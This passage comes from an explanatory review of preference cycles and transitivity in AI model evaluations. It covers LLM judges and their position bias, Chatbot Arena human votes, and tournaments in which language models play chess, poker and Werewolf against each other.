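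Xu and colleagues conclude that GPT-3.5-Turbo, the weaker judge, is less transitive. Their measure of soft intransitivity, which does not use the tie band, supports this. On single prompts, it was about twice as high for GPT-3.5-Turbo as for the stronger judge. But the gap in contradictions comes entirely from ties. Without the tie band, both judges produced cycles on about 1.3% of prompts, averaged over the four triples. Xu and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5-Turbo often failed to identify the better answer and instead used fixed preferences, such as favoring longer answers, which produce no cycles.

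GPT-4-Turbo produced the most cycles among the three close models, as expected, but even there the rate was only about a ninth of the coin-flip rate. Models with similar average scores can still give clearly different answers to a given prompt, so a judge can rank the answers in a definite order on most prompts even if the models tie overall.

### Why the average had no cycle

For the three close models, GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts formed a cycle on 23 of the 805 prompts. If all 23 cycles ran in the same direction and we broke each one by reversing the verdict on the same pair, that pair's average preference would change by at most 2.9 percentage points. Cycles in opposite directions partly cancel each other. So cycles on single prompts can change the winner of a pair only if the two models are already within a few points of even.

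Averaging could still have created a cycle from preferences that were consistent on each prompt, as in the earlier example with coding, writing and maths, but it did not do so in any of the 1,140 triples. AlpacaEval's prompts may favour different models, but not strongly enough, or not in the right pattern, to produce a cycle.

Soft intransitivity also shrank with averaging. Xu and colleagues measured it by predicting each win probability in a triple from the other two with the Bradley-Terry formula, then calculating the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the predicted and observed probabilities, which is zero when the two match. For GPT-4-Turbo, the average divergence was between 0.11 and 0.14 on single prompts in the four triples, but 0.0004 in the averaged matrix for all 20 models.

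A second version of the matrix used only one of the four calls for each comparison, picked at random, so the order of the answers was also random. There was now a cycle in which Qwen1.5-72B beat Yi-34B, Yi-34B beat Claude 3 Opus, and Claude 3 Opus beat Qwen1.5-72B. Over 50 repetitions, the average divergence was about a third higher than with all four calls.

These three models ranked seventh, eighth and ninth in the original matrix. Their Elo ratings were within 12 points of each other, and a 12-point gap implies a win rate of about 52%. With 805 prompts, the standard error of a win rate can be as high as 1.8 points, so random order could easily reverse one of the results. This cycle is better evidence of a tier than of cyclic preferences.

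### Rankings that depend on the baseline

AlpacaEval normally compares every model only with GPT-4-Turbo and ranks the models by their win rates against it. Xu and colleagues tried each of the 20 models as the baseline instead. Only 20% of the models had the same rank in all 20 lists, and two lists agreed on 61% of positions on average.

A ranking can depend on the baseline even when there is no cycle. In Xing's example, A beats B in 60% of comparisons and C in 60%, while B beats C in 88%. B therefore ranks first when C is the baseline, but A ranks first when B is the baseline. Soft intransitivity is enough to produce this, and sampling noise can also produce it when models are close.

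Comparing every model with every other and fitting Bradley-Terry scores removes the need to choose a baseline. The published correlations imply that AlpacaEval, which uses a single baseline, ordered 35 of the 190 pairs among 20 models differently from Chatbot Arena. Comparing every pair reduced this to 30, and also correcting for the judge's preference for long answers reduced it to 13. The preference for length, which causes no cycles, therefore accounted for more of the disagreement than the single baseline did.

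### Position bias

Position bias is a tendency to favour the answer in a particular place in the prompt, regardless of what the answer says. An extreme example is a judge that always picks the first answer. If it sees each pair once, in random order, each answer is equally likely to win, and on average a quarter of triples are cycles. If it sees each pair in both orders, each answer wins once, so every pair ties and there are no contradictions.

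Showing the judge both orders therefore reduces the bias and also reveals it. Position decided the verdict if the judge picked the same place both times, but not if it picked the same answer. For GPT-4-Turbo, using both orders instead of a random one reduced contradictions by 17% to 44%.

To find out how much of the remaining inconsistency came from position, Xu and colleagues separated the prompts on which all three verdicts survived the swap from those on which at least one changed. These are GPT-4-Turbo's results for the three close models:

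| | Prompts | Contradictions | Cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three verdicts survived the swap | 217 | 1 | 1 |
| At least one verdict changed | 588 | 67 | 22 |

The paper argues that position bias is not the only cause, because some contradictions remain when the order has no effect. The judge may weigh different qualities in different pairs, as in rock, paper, scissors. The evidence for this in these three models is a single prompt. But the 67 contradictions in the second row may not all come from position bias, because order matters most when two answers are close, and other kinds of error are also more likely then.

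Reducing position bias does not always make a judge more transitive. In one experiment, requiring GPT-4-Turbo to explain its reasoning before choosing raised the number of prompts unaffected by order from 217 to 301, but it also raised contradictions from 68 to 153 and cycles from 23 to 47. A checklist of criteria for each instruction had little effect, with 64 contradictions instead of 68.

Zarei, Chang and colleagues applied the swap test to newer judges in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026). Four models summarised 200 science articles from the Guardian, and four judges (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5-mini, DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-OSS-120b) compared the summaries in pairs. The judges had also written some of the summaries. Each summary was about a tenth as long as its article, so a preference for length could have little effect.

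Between 24% and 53% of the verdicts changed with the order of the summaries. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and prompt layout, the changed verdicts favoured the summary next to the article. When the article came first, DeepSeek-V3.1's changed verdicts favoured the first summary 52 times as often as the second. When the article came last, they favoured the second summary 3.6 times as often as the first.

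The verdicts that stayed the same after the swap almost never formed a cycle. The study had 800 triples, four for each article, and a triple counted as decided if all three verdicts stayed the same. In each of the eight combinations, at most 1.7% of the decided triples were cycles, and four combinations had none.

A judge that tossed a coin on every call would pick the same summary in both orders half the time. It would decide one triple in eight, or 100 of the 800 on average, and 25% of those would be cycles. The least consistent combinations decided only 117 to 161 triples, not many more than 100, but their cycle rates were far below 25%, so their consistent verdicts were not random.

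But the swap test also removes the triples in which cycles are most likely. Suppose a judge scores the quality of each summary on a single scale, then adds a fixed bonus to the one in the favoured position. A verdict passes the swap test only if the quality scores differ by more than the bonus, and those verdicts always favour the summary with the higher quality score. The low cycle rate is therefore weak evidence about summaries that the judge found hard to separate.

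Zarei and colleagues cut the number of pairs affected by order by 44% to 65% when they let the judge answer "equal" and had it first assess the summaries on separate criteria. An "equal" in both orders counts as consistent, which is reasonable for near-equal summaries, but the judge is more stable partly because it no longer has to rank them.

### Newer judges and other ways of counting

Later studies report cycle rates anywhere from zero to 15%, but they do not all count the same thing. Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026), in *LFQA-HP-1M*, tested three judges on long answers to open questions:

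| Judge | Cycle rate | Agreement with human preferences | Change when the answers swap places |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 69.4% | +0.5 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 12.2% | 68.4% | −1.7 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.3% | 68.3% | −2.0 points |

Each verdict was the majority of three calls. Repeating a call reduces random variation but does not remove position bias unless the order also changes. The judge with the fewest cycles was also the least affected by order. This is consistent with position bias causing some of the cycles, but three judges are too few to establish it.

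It is uncertain which chance rate applies to these figures. Jahan and colleagues call a triple "not testable" if the first two verdicts already rule out a cycle, for example because B beat both A and C. If the rates include such triples, coin flips would give 25%. If they cover only triples where a cycle is still possible, coin flips would give 50%. All three judges did better than chance either way.

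The judges' cycle rates differ by a factor of three, but their agreement with people differs by about one percentage point, so choosing a judge by its cycle rate would improve accuracy very little.

Cycles can be rare overall and still affect many prompts. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) found that 0.8% to 4.1% of triples were cycles, depending on the judge, but 33% to 50% of documents had at least one. For one document, 30% of the triples in Mistral Small's verdicts were cycles, about what coin flips would give. The cycles were concentrated in a small share of documents, typically those where the systems' outputs differed only slightly.

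The same study tested a ranking method that reverses the fewest verdicts needed to remove every cycle. The method gave the best ranking for one of the four judges but did no better than counting wins for the other three. Most documents had few cycles, so there were few verdicts to reverse.

The most recent judges in this group of studies are two small models from 2026, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.4-nano. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026) tested them along with four open models from the Ministral and Gemma families. The judges compared texts that people had already rated, 200 school reading passages and 200 student essays, and saw each pair in both orders. A verdict that changed with the order counted as a tie.

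The rate of cycles was 0.0% for all six judges on both sets of texts. There were contradictions, but all involved ties. As in the study of summaries, treating changed verdicts as ties removes many of the close comparisons that might otherwise have formed cycles.

A cycle rate of zero does not show how well a judge ranks. On the reading passages, the correlation with the human ranking was 0.83 for GPT-5.4-mini and 0.69 for GPT-5.4-nano. Gemma-3-4B kept its verdict after the swap on only 22% of pairs, yet its correlation was 0.68, close to GPT-5.4-nano's. Its verdicts on texts far apart in quality were enough to recover much of the human ranking.

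Brocai and Becker recommend checking a judge's consistency on pairs that are far apart, because an error there does more harm to the ranking. Across the 12 cases, consistency on those pairs had a correlation of 0.90 with ranking accuracy. The overall rate of contradictions had a weaker correlation of −0.61, which was not significant after correction for multiple tests. This advice is good for choosing a judge but doesn't help with the order inside a tier, where every pair is close.

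### Discarding comparisons that form cycles

Some researchers treat cycles as errors and remove them from the data, as *ELSPR* does to train better judges. It reports that Qwen2.5-Max's preferences are 68% non-transitive. This figure is the share of answers that belong to a group in which every answer can reach every other along a path of wins or ties, excluding groups where all the answers tie. It therefore can't be compared directly with the low rates in the other studies, which measure something else.

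A single tie can greatly raise this measure. Suppose a judge ranks seven answers perfectly, except that its verdict on the best and the worst changes with the order in which they are shown. *ELSPR* counts that pair as a tie, which links the bottom of the ranking back to the top and puts all seven answers into one group. The measure is then 100%, even though 20 of the 21 pairs fit the ranking and there is no cycle of wins.

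To clean the data, the method ranks the answers within each group by their number of wins and discards the verdicts that disagree with this order. About 80% of the verdicts remain. The paper then trained copies of a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, on Qwen2.5-Max's verdicts:

| Training data | Answers in non-transitive groups | Agreement with human preferences |
|---|---|---|
| All verdicts | 64.3% | 66.5% |
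| Cleaned verdicts | 50.5% | 67.1% |

Discarding a random 20% of the verdicts did not produce the same improvement in transitivity, so it mattered which verdicts were removed. But cleaning mainly made the smaller model more consistent and barely increased its agreement with people. Qwen2.5-Max itself agreed with people 68.9% of the time, more than the models trained on its cleaned verdicts, although it was much less transitive than they were.

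Huang, Sun and Yang (2026), in *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs*, discard whole prompts instead of single verdicts. They used MT-Bench, which has ten questions in each of eight categories, and 20 models:

1. GPT-5.2 writes four paraphrases of each question, which makes 50 prompts per category.
2. The models answer every prompt, and a judge compares all 190 pairs of answers.
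3. For each prompt, a program counts the cycles of three and four models. It includes cycles with some ties but not those made up only of ties.
4. The 25 prompts with the fewest cycles in each category go into a Bradley-Terry ranking.

The judges were GPT-5 and M-Prometheus-14B, an open model trained for judging. This table gives the average correlation with Chatbot Arena's rankings, converted from the distances in the paper:

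| Prompts used in each category | GPT-5 | M-Prometheus-14B |
|---|---|---|
| The 25 with the fewest cycles | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| The best two versions of each question | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| All 50 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| Original questions only | 0.85 | 0.81 |

Filtering helped on average, but not in every category. With GPT-5 as judge, almost all of the gain over using all 50 prompts came from extraction and writing. In the other six categories, the gains and losses cancelled out. Chatbot Arena has no extraction category, so the comparison for extraction used its instruction-following ranking.

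The full filter's advantage for GPT-5 seems to come from leaving out certain questions rather than from finding better wordings. Keeping the two best versions of every question (second row) removes badly worded prompts but no questions, and for GPT-5 this was no better than using everything. The full filter can drop a question altogether.

This makes it more important to know why the discarded questions produced cycles. If the judge was guessing, removing those questions reduces noise. If each answer was best on a different criterion, the cycle may reflect a real conflict between the criteria. The number of cycles does not distinguish these cases. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that if preferences are truly cyclic, their method can only give the closest single order. They also note that a judge with a consistent bias would pass the filter.

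Their theoretical argument has the same limit, because it assumes that a true order exists and that every verdict has the same chance, above one half, of agreeing with it. Under these assumptions, a majority vote can recover the order from about half as many sets of comparisons if all the sets are cycle-free than if they are unfiltered. But finding enough cycle-free sets may require collecting far more comparisons.

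The filter removes only disagreement within a prompt, so it would not remove every real cycle. In the example with coding, writing and maths prompts, each prompt gives a consistent order, so all of them would pass and the cycle in the average would remain.

Filtering out the prompts that produce the most cycles can change how far apart the models appear. These tend to be prompts on which many answers are nearly equal, so the remaining prompts separate the models more clearly, and a tier of close models may look like a strict ranking. Anyone testing whether a group of models contains tiers or cycles should therefore build the win matrix from the unfiltered set of prompts.

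## Do human votes on Chatbot Arena contain cycles?

A few cycles appear in Arena votes, but their margins are very small where known. In each of the five sets of Arena votes examined in one study, one model beat every other model. The votes also deviate from a single scale of strength slightly more than chance would explain, but this can happen without any cycle.

### Different users decide different pairs

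A visitor to Chatbot Arena types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models chosen by the platform, and votes for one of them or calls a tie. Each vote records one person's opinion of one pair on one prompt. The people who compare model A with model B are mostly different from those who compare B with C, and they ask about different things.

An Arena cycle is harder to interpret than one from a judge that sees every pair on the same prompts, because the mix of prompts can create a cycle, and so can differences between the groups of users who decide each pair. In an invented example from Khalaf and colleagues, English-speaking users rank three models consistently, while Spanish-speaking users' majority preferences form a cycle. In both groups, the preferred model in each pair wins 80% of the time. The pooled votes contain the cycle only if Spanish speakers cast more than half of them,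 so a change in who visits the site could create or remove the cycle.

### A small departure from a single scale

Xing tested whether one score per model can explain a public release of 57,477 Arena votes on 64 models. The top two were previews of GPT-4 from November 2023 and January 2024, so these votes concern models far behind today's best. The test had five steps:

1. Drop the ties, which made up 31% of the votes, and keep pairs with at least 100 remaining votes. The largest connected group had 32 models, 74 pairs and 15,001 votes.
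2. Calculate the log-odds for each pair, after adding half a vote to each side so that a one-sided result does not give an infinite value.
3. Find the scores whose differences come closest to these log-odds, giving more weight to pairs with more votes.
4. Subtract those differences from the log-odds. No set of scores can account for the remainder. Its share of the total, with both measured as weighted sums of squares, is the cyclic share.
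5. Fit a Bradley-Terry model, use it to simulate the same number of votes for each pair 2,000 times, and calculate the cyclic share each time.

The simulations assume that a single scale is correct, so their cyclic share comes only from noise. It averaged 2.5% and exceeded 3.5% in only one simulation in twenty. The cyclic share of the real votes was 4.2% (p = 0.008).

The departure is real by this test, but tiny. Xing measured it in bits, where a fair coin toss carries one bit of information. Single scores lost 0.0034 bits per vote compared with the observed win rates, or about 0.0013 bits after a correction for noise. For two nearly even models, the corrected loss is equivalent to misjudging the win rate by about two percentage points.

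The cyclic share does not measure how many cycles there are. In the earlier example, A beats B and B beats C 60% of the time, and A beats C 55% of the time. There is no cycle, but the cyclic share is 34% if all pairs count equally. Xing's result is therefore evidence of soft intransitivity, but does not show that majority preferences form a cycle.

Finding no cycles in these votes would not show that none exist. The 74 pairs are 15% of the 496 that 32 models can form. If the platform had picked the pairs at random, we would expect only about 16 of the 4,960 triples to have all three of their pairs among the 74.

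*A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (Toyoda, 2026) proposes a test that can give positive evidence against cycles. The test assumes that the majorities fit no ranking, even one with ties, and checks whether the votes rule that out. Xing's pairs average about 200 votes each. With that many votes, three models pass if each beats the next with a little over 55% of the votes and the best beats the worst with a little over 57%. Models much closer than that would usually fail the test, even if their true order were consistent.

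### How firm is the result?

Xing's result holds when the minimum number of votes per pair is 50 (p = 0.046) or 200 (p = 0.008). But if each tie counts as half a win for both models, the p-value on the same pairs rises to 0.06, and the excess is no longer significant once pairs with few votes are included. Chatbot Arena counts ties this way, so the evidence is borderline under its own rule.

The cause is also uncertain. Xing's theory is that voters notice some differences between answers more easily than others, which could distort a leaderboard, as in the example where the Condorcet winner ranks second. If this is right, there should be more cycles where answers are hard to evaluate. The cyclic share was 8.1% on coding prompts, against 4.5% expected from noise, and 4.1% on creative prompts, against 2.9%. On maths prompts there was no excess. This order fits the theory, but the votes in each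 category are sparse, and even the coding result has a p-value of 0.088.

Xing gives two caveats. The votes pool many prompts and users, which can produce a cyclic part even if no voter has trouble noticing differences, and the analysis covers only the pairs the platform chose to compare. Another problem is that the simulations treat votes as independent. Luo and Liu (2026), in *Likelihood-Free Significant Rankability Test through Hodge Projection*, point out that repeated judgments may depend on one another, which can make this kind of test unreliable. If a few people cast many of the votes on one pair, the real noise would be larger than the simulated noise, and a share of 4.2% would be less surprising.

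Luo and Liu use the same split of the results but test the opposite assumption. Their test keeps the size of every margin, randomizes its direction with a coin flip, and checks whether one score per model explains more of the real results than of the randomized ones. When every pair has exactly one result, the test is equivalent to counting cyclic triples. They applied it to Arena votes on two groups of older open models. The test agreed with a Bradley-Terry analysis for the LLaMA group, but the two methods gave contrasting evidence for the Pythia group. Luo and Liu stress that failing to detect an order does not show that none exists.

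### Winners above faint cycles

Gharat, Karamchandani and Nair (2026), in *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback*, looked at the majorities directly. They designed a method for finding the best model at the lowest cost, which works only if there is a Condorcet winner, so they checked for one in several collections of votes. Five came from Arena:

| Votes on | Condorcet winner | Cycle among the others |
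|---|---|---|
| Text, early models | GPT-4 | RWKV-4-Raven-14B, ChatGLM-6B, GPT4All-13B |
| Text, newer models | Llama 4 Maverick | None |
| Questions about images | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| Web search | Perplexity Reasoning Pro | None |
| Image generation | Model A (name withheld) | Models B, D, C |

Even the newer language models here date from 2025 or earlier.

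Gharat and colleagues suggest that people judge images more subjectively than text or search results, which makes the preferences less orderly. The number of models could also explain part of the difference. The eight image generators form 56 triples. The five newer text models form only ten, and only the four without the winner could be cycles. If coin flips decided each comparison among the other four models, there would be no cycles 37.5% of the time.

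The early text votes, from 2023, contain both a clear winner and a cycle. Lanctot and colleagues calculated Copeland scores for the 20 models in these votes, and GPT-4 beat each of the other 19. If coin flips decided every pair, the chance of some model beating all the others would be about 1 in 26,000. The next four models are also strictly ordered, each beating every model below it.

Given the Copeland scores, three-way cycles are possible only among the models ranked 12th to 17th. In that group, ChatGLM beat only GPT4All, and GPT4All beat the other four models. Each of those four beat ChatGLM, so there are four cycles among the 1,140 triples, all of which depend on ChatGLM's win over GPT4All.

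That win was probably very narrow. When Lanctot and colleagues sorted the models with maximal lotteries, RWKV, ChatGLM and GPT4All shared a level, with probabilities of about 8.3%, 8.3% and 83%. Each model's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two, so RWKV's margin over ChatGLM was ten times as large as each of the other margins. Margins of ten, one and one votes would fit these probabilities, and in that case changing one vote could remove all four cycles.

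The image generators give a good example of one strong model above a tier. These are the win rates for the top five:

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 62% | 60% | 63% | 64% |
| B | 38% | – | 49% | 52% | 50% |
| C | 40% | 51% | – | 48% | 51% |
| D | 37% | 48% | 52% | – | 50% |
| E | 36% | 50% | 49% | 50% | – |

A beats each of the others with a win rate of at least 60%. B, C, D and E form a tier below A. Their win rates against each other are all within two points of 50%, and each has a win rate of at least 57% against each of the three remaining models. Within this tier, B beats D, D beats C, and C beats B, which makes a cycle.

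Gharat and colleagues give no vote counts for these pairs. Even a win rate of 52% would be two standard errors above half only with about 2,500 votes or more. If four models were equal and a coin flip decided each pair, at least one cycle would appear 62.5% of the time, so we should expect a cycle like this one from a tier. With every pair weighted equally, the cyclic share of the full eight-model table is about 1.3%, less than a third of the share Xing found, even though this table contains a cycle.

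Gemini 2.5 Pro was probably also the Condorcet winner in the LMArena votes that Khalaf and colleagues used, since their maximal lottery assigned it all the probability.

### Votes between near-copies

Comparisons between related models are one place where a single scale fails in a predictable way. Bakshi and colleagues multiplied the gap between two models' scores by a number that depends on how the models are related. For unrelated models the number is 1, which gives the ordinary Bradley-Terry model. For related models, they estimated it from 1.8 million votes on 129 models, cast between April 2023 and August 2024, and again from 135,634 votes on 53 newer models, cast between April and July 2025:

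| Relation | 2023–24 votes | 2025 votes |
|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model | 1.37 | 1.24 |
| Sizes of one generation | 1.26 | 1.15 |
| Other models from one lab | 1.12 | 1.17 |

Llama 3 70B, for example, beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their 7,797 decisive votes, while their results against common opponents imply only 60.3%. The 2025 estimates are less certain. Together they differ significantly from a plain Bradley-Terry model (p = 0.004), but there are too few votes to establish each one separately.

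The multipliers cannot create a cycle, and they hardly change the leaderboard. Adding them to the 2023–24 fit moved no model by more than 8 Elo points, and no two related models swapped places. About 89% of the votes compared unrelated models, so those votes largely determine the scores.

Ties affect this result, as they did in Xing's test. Users called a tie in 44% of votes between versions of the same model, compared with 35% for unrelated models. When Bakshi and colleagues included all ties in their analysis, the multiplier for versions fell from 1.37 to 1.21, while the other two multipliers stayed nearly the same.

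The near-copy effect does not fit Xing's explanation well. As Bakshi and colleagues note, limited attention should make votes less decisive when two models are hard to tell apart, but votes between near-copies are more decisive. Differences in prompts do not seem to explain the effect either. Adjusting for the mix of prompts left the 2023–24 multipliers almost unchanged, and letting each model's score vary across 20 topics made the 2025 multipliers larger. But 20 topics are a coarse division, so finer differences between prompts could still matter.

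The same study tested whether more flexible models predict Arena votes better than Bradley-Terry does. One was a general preference model, which gives each language model several numbers instead of one and can represent cycles. None of the flexible models improved predictions of new votes by more than about 0.0003 bits per vote, and they did worse than Bradley-Terry on pairs they had not seen. If the 1.8 million votes contain cyclic preferences, these preferences are too weak or too irregular to help predict which model wins.

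### Why two votes can change the leader

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, used the same 57,477 votes as Xing and found that removing two of them, or 0.003%, changes which model ranks first. The two GPT-4 previews at the top had almost the same Bradley-Terry score, which explains the change without a cycle.

Huang and colleagues found the two votes by estimating how much each vote affected the difference between the two scores. They then removed the most influential votes and refitted the Bradley-Terry model to confirm the change. In both votes, one of the GPT-4 previews had lost to a much weaker model, once on a question about Python packages and once on a request for C++ project ideas. (The paper is inconsistent about which preview was originally first.) Bradley-Terry predicts that a top model will nearly always beat such a weak opponent, so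 losing to one lowers its score more than losing to an equal would.

Removing the two votes swapped the order of the two previews' scores but left their head-to-head result unchanged, because neither vote compared the previews with each other. Every majority among the top models also stayed the same.

If closeness is the cause, the leader should be harder to displace when its nearest rivals are absent, and it was. Changing the leader required removing 38 votes when the second-placed model was excluded, and 63 when the models in second to fifth place were excluded. A ranking of basketball teams was also sensitive to a few results, as removing 17 of 109,892 NBA games changed the top team. By contrast, changing the leader on MT-Bench required removing 92 of 3,355 expert votes (2.7%). MT-Bench had only six models and used questions designed to separate them.

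The two votes are a worst case, chosen for their effect. When Huang and colleagues removed 1% of the Arena votes at random, the same model stayed first in 77 of 100 trials. With 0.1% removed, it stayed first in 97% of trials.

Arena also publishes ranks based on confidence intervals, which let models share a place when their intervals overlap. Under these ranks, changing the group in first place took 29 votes instead of two. A shared first place is a fair way to report two models this close, but neither the intervals nor the scores can reveal a cycle.

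## Do models form cycles when they play games against each other?

Programs that play games can form real cycles, but recent tournaments have not clearly shown a lasting cycle among language models. Some tournaments produced a complete order or clear tiers. Those that reported many cycles either played very few games per pair or compared programs other than language models.

### Styles that beat one another

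Styles of play can cause cycles in games, even though there are no voters to disagree. In two-player poker, suppose one player raises with almost any hand, a second folds unless the hand is strong, and a third calls with anything decent. The raiser beats the folder by taking many small pots. The caller beats the raiser by winning larger pots, since the raiser's hands are often weak. The folder beats the caller, who keeps calling bets that the folder makes only with strong hands.

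How common such cycles are may depend on skill. Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, argued that the games people enjoy share two features. Practice makes players better, so strong players reliably beat weak ones. But players of similar skill can choose among many styles, some of which counter others. If all ways of playing were stacked by strength, with the width at each height showing how many of them form cycles, the stack would be shaped like a spinning top. It would be narrow at the bottom because few ways of playing lose to everything, and narrow at the upper end because style matters less as play improves. Cycles should therefore be most common at intermediate skill.

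The paper also proves that very long cycles exist in many games. The proof uses a kind of secret handshake:

1. Each program in a group uses its first moves to spell out its own number.
2. It reads its opponent's number from the opponent's first moves.
3. It looks up both numbers in an agreed table and plays to win or to lose accordingly.

If either side can still win after these opening moves, the programs can produce any pattern of wins and losses among themselves, including one huge cycle. Tic-tac-toe allows 47 such programs, and Go allows a cycle of at least 2^1000. But these programs lose some games on purpose, so the proof shows that the rules allow such cycles, not that serious players form them.

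To study more ordinary play, Czarnecki and colleagues used search methods of different strengths to generate about 1,000 programs for most of the nine games they tested. They sorted the programs into levels by removing one group at a time, much as in iterated maximal lotteries. The largest levels were those of medium strength, as the hypothesis predicts. In Blotto, which theorists study but few people play for fun, the levels instead kept getting larger towards the top.

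The leading language models may still form cycles, because even the best one in a tournament may be only a middling player of the game.

### Tiers in chess

Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Game Arena*, describe a platform run by Kaggle, a data science site, where language models play chess, poker and Werewolf. Newer models have since replaced the ones in the paper, which were among the strongest in February 2026. In chess, each pair played 40 games, 20 with each colour, and a model lost if it failed four times in a row to give a legal move. A second tournament started each game from one of 20 popular openings. These are the Elo ratings, with the weakest model fixed at zero:

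| | Rating (95% interval) | Rating with set openings |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1325 (1217–1428) | 1253 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1297 (1205–1405) | 1263 |
| o3 | 1009 (928–1107) | 934 |
| GPT-5.2 | 933 (849–1018) | 889 |
| Grok 4 | 773 (701–868) | 739 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 632 (556–725) | 635 |
| GPT-5 mini | 525 (425–603) | 484 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 236 (163–323) | 252 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 189 (124–277) | 228 |
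| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 122 (50–211) | 102 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0 | 0 |

The two Gemini models form a clear tier. The 28 points between them imply a win rate of 54% for the higher-rated model, while the 288 points between Gemini 3 Flash and o3 imply 84%. Another gap, of 289 points, lies below GPT-5 mini. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues put o3 and GPT-5.2 in a second tier and the next three models in a third, but that boundary is less certain because the intervals of GPT-5.2 and Grok 4 overlap slightly. The ratings of the five models from o3 to GPT-5 mini look more like a gradual decline than two separate tiers.

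The second tournament is a good check on the tiers. In the first, the models all favoured the Sicilian Defence, which could have hidden differences in style. With varied openings, only the two Gemini models changed places, and both large gaps remained. We would expect this result from tiers, since models in the same tier can easily swap places without closing the gaps between tiers.

The paper counts cycles only for Werewolf, but chance would rarely produce one in these chess results. The three Claude models are the closest in rating. If their ratings are right and we ignore draws, 40 games per pair would produce a cycle among them only about 2% of the time, so a cycle in a chess table like this one would be worth investigating.

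### Winnings and wins in poker

In the poker tournament, each pair of the ten models played 20,000 hands, in sessions of 100. They played every deal twice, swapping seats and cards, to reduce the effect of luck. GPT-5.2 won the most chips. It was also the Condorcet winner, because it beat each of the other nine models in 57% to 76% of their matches.

Among the models ranked below GPT-5.2, chip totals and match records differed considerably. Grok 4 came third by chips but had a winning record against only three opponents. It ranked that high because of large wins over weak opponents, such as GPT-5 mini, which it beat in 90% of matches. GPT-5 mini finished last by a wide margin, yet it beat Gemini 3 Pro in 65% of matches and Gemini 3 Flash in 55%.

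Differences in style may explain these upsets. GPT-5 mini raised with 98% of its hands when it was first to act, more than any other model. Gemini 3 Pro folded to such raises 44% of the time, also more than any other model, while GPT-5.2 folded only 8%. A player who raises constantly wins many small pots from opponents who fold often but loses large pots to opponents who rarely fold.

These results are hard to fit into a single ranking. GPT-5 mini beat both Geminis and lost to the other seven models. If either Gemini beat one of those seven, then that model, GPT-5 mini and the Gemini form a cycle. Without ties, the table is free of cycles only if both Geminis lost to all seven. These include DeepSeek V3.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast, which lost chips overall, while Gemini 3 Flash won some. This is still possible, because a player who folds often can lose most sessions by a little and win a few by a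 lot.

If a match is one session of 100 hands, each pair played 200 hands, and the standard error of a win rate near 50% is about 3.5 points. Chance would then be unlikely to explain GPT-5 mini's win over Gemini 3 Pro, but it could explain the win over Gemini 3 Flash.

### Werewolf with many games and with few

Werewolf is a game of deception for eight players, two of whom are secretly werewolves. The werewolves eliminate a player each night, and each day everyone discusses who the werewolves might be and votes to expel a suspect. Of the six villagers, one can learn other players' roles and another can protect players at night.

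Eight models played 31,472 games. To compare them in pairs, Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues counted a win for one model over another whenever the first was on the winning team and the second on the losing team. The win matrix had no cycles. Gemini 3 Pro beat all seven others, Gemini 3 Flash beat six, and so on down to GPT-5 mini, which beat none. If a coin flip had decided each pair, 14 of the 56 triples of models would have been cyclic on average.

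They then drew games at random from the full set, with repeats allowed, and counted the cycles in each sample:

| Games in each sample | Average number of cycles |
|---|---|
| 31,472 | 0.047 |
| 1,000 | 2.048 |

A study of the same models with only 1,000 games would therefore find about two cycles on average, even though the full results contain none.

The reason is that several of the models have similar ratings. Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 are rated 124, 122 and 110, which imply that Gemini beats GPT-5.2 50.3% of the time and Claude 52% of the time. If eight different models play each game, 12 of the 28 pairs are on opposite teams. A thousand games then give about 430 results per pair, with a standard error of 2.4 percentage points, which is larger than Gemini's margin above 50% against either model. The full set of games gives about 13,500 results per pair and a standard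 error of 0.4 points.

Even the full set doesn't settle whether Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2 is second. This uncertainty produces few cycles because swapping two neighbours in a ranking gives another ranking. A cycle requires an upset between models at least two places apart, or two upsets at once.

The evidence that the models have a true order comes from the full table of results, which contains no cycles. Larger samples from that table resemble it more closely, so the fall in the number of cycles is not separate evidence of an order. If the full table had contained a clear cycle, larger samples would have reproduced it more reliably. The resampling shows how easily a smaller study could have missed the order.

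The result is also weak evidence about other games. Each Werewolf result depends on six other players, and teammates and roles change from game to game. Averaging over these tends to hide any advantage one model's style has against another's. In a two-player game, that advantage would affect every result between the two models.

### Tournaments with many cycles

Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Who is a Better Player*, had 20 language models play five board games, including one whose rules the two players negotiated first. Each pair played each game three times, and the best of three decided the winner. The study counted loops, which are chains of wins that return to where they started:

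| Game | Loops | Models in the largest loop |
|---|---|---|
| Gomoku (five in a row) | 93 | 17 |
| Negotiated rules | 93 | 19 |
| Reversi | 79 | 17 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 79 | 19 |
| Chess | 8 | 6 |

Three games per pair are too few to support Zhou and colleagues' conclusion that a model's ability does not carry over from one opponent to another. A model that wins 60% of its games against a rival will lose a best-of-three match 35% of the time. A single upset, such as the lowest-ranked model beating the highest-ranked, can also create a large cycle.

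Gomoku had as many loops as any other game, but it also had a strong order, with average wins ranging from 1 to 17 out of 19. Chess had few loops, but this is not evidence of an order, because most chess games were draws and a draw cannot be part of a loop.

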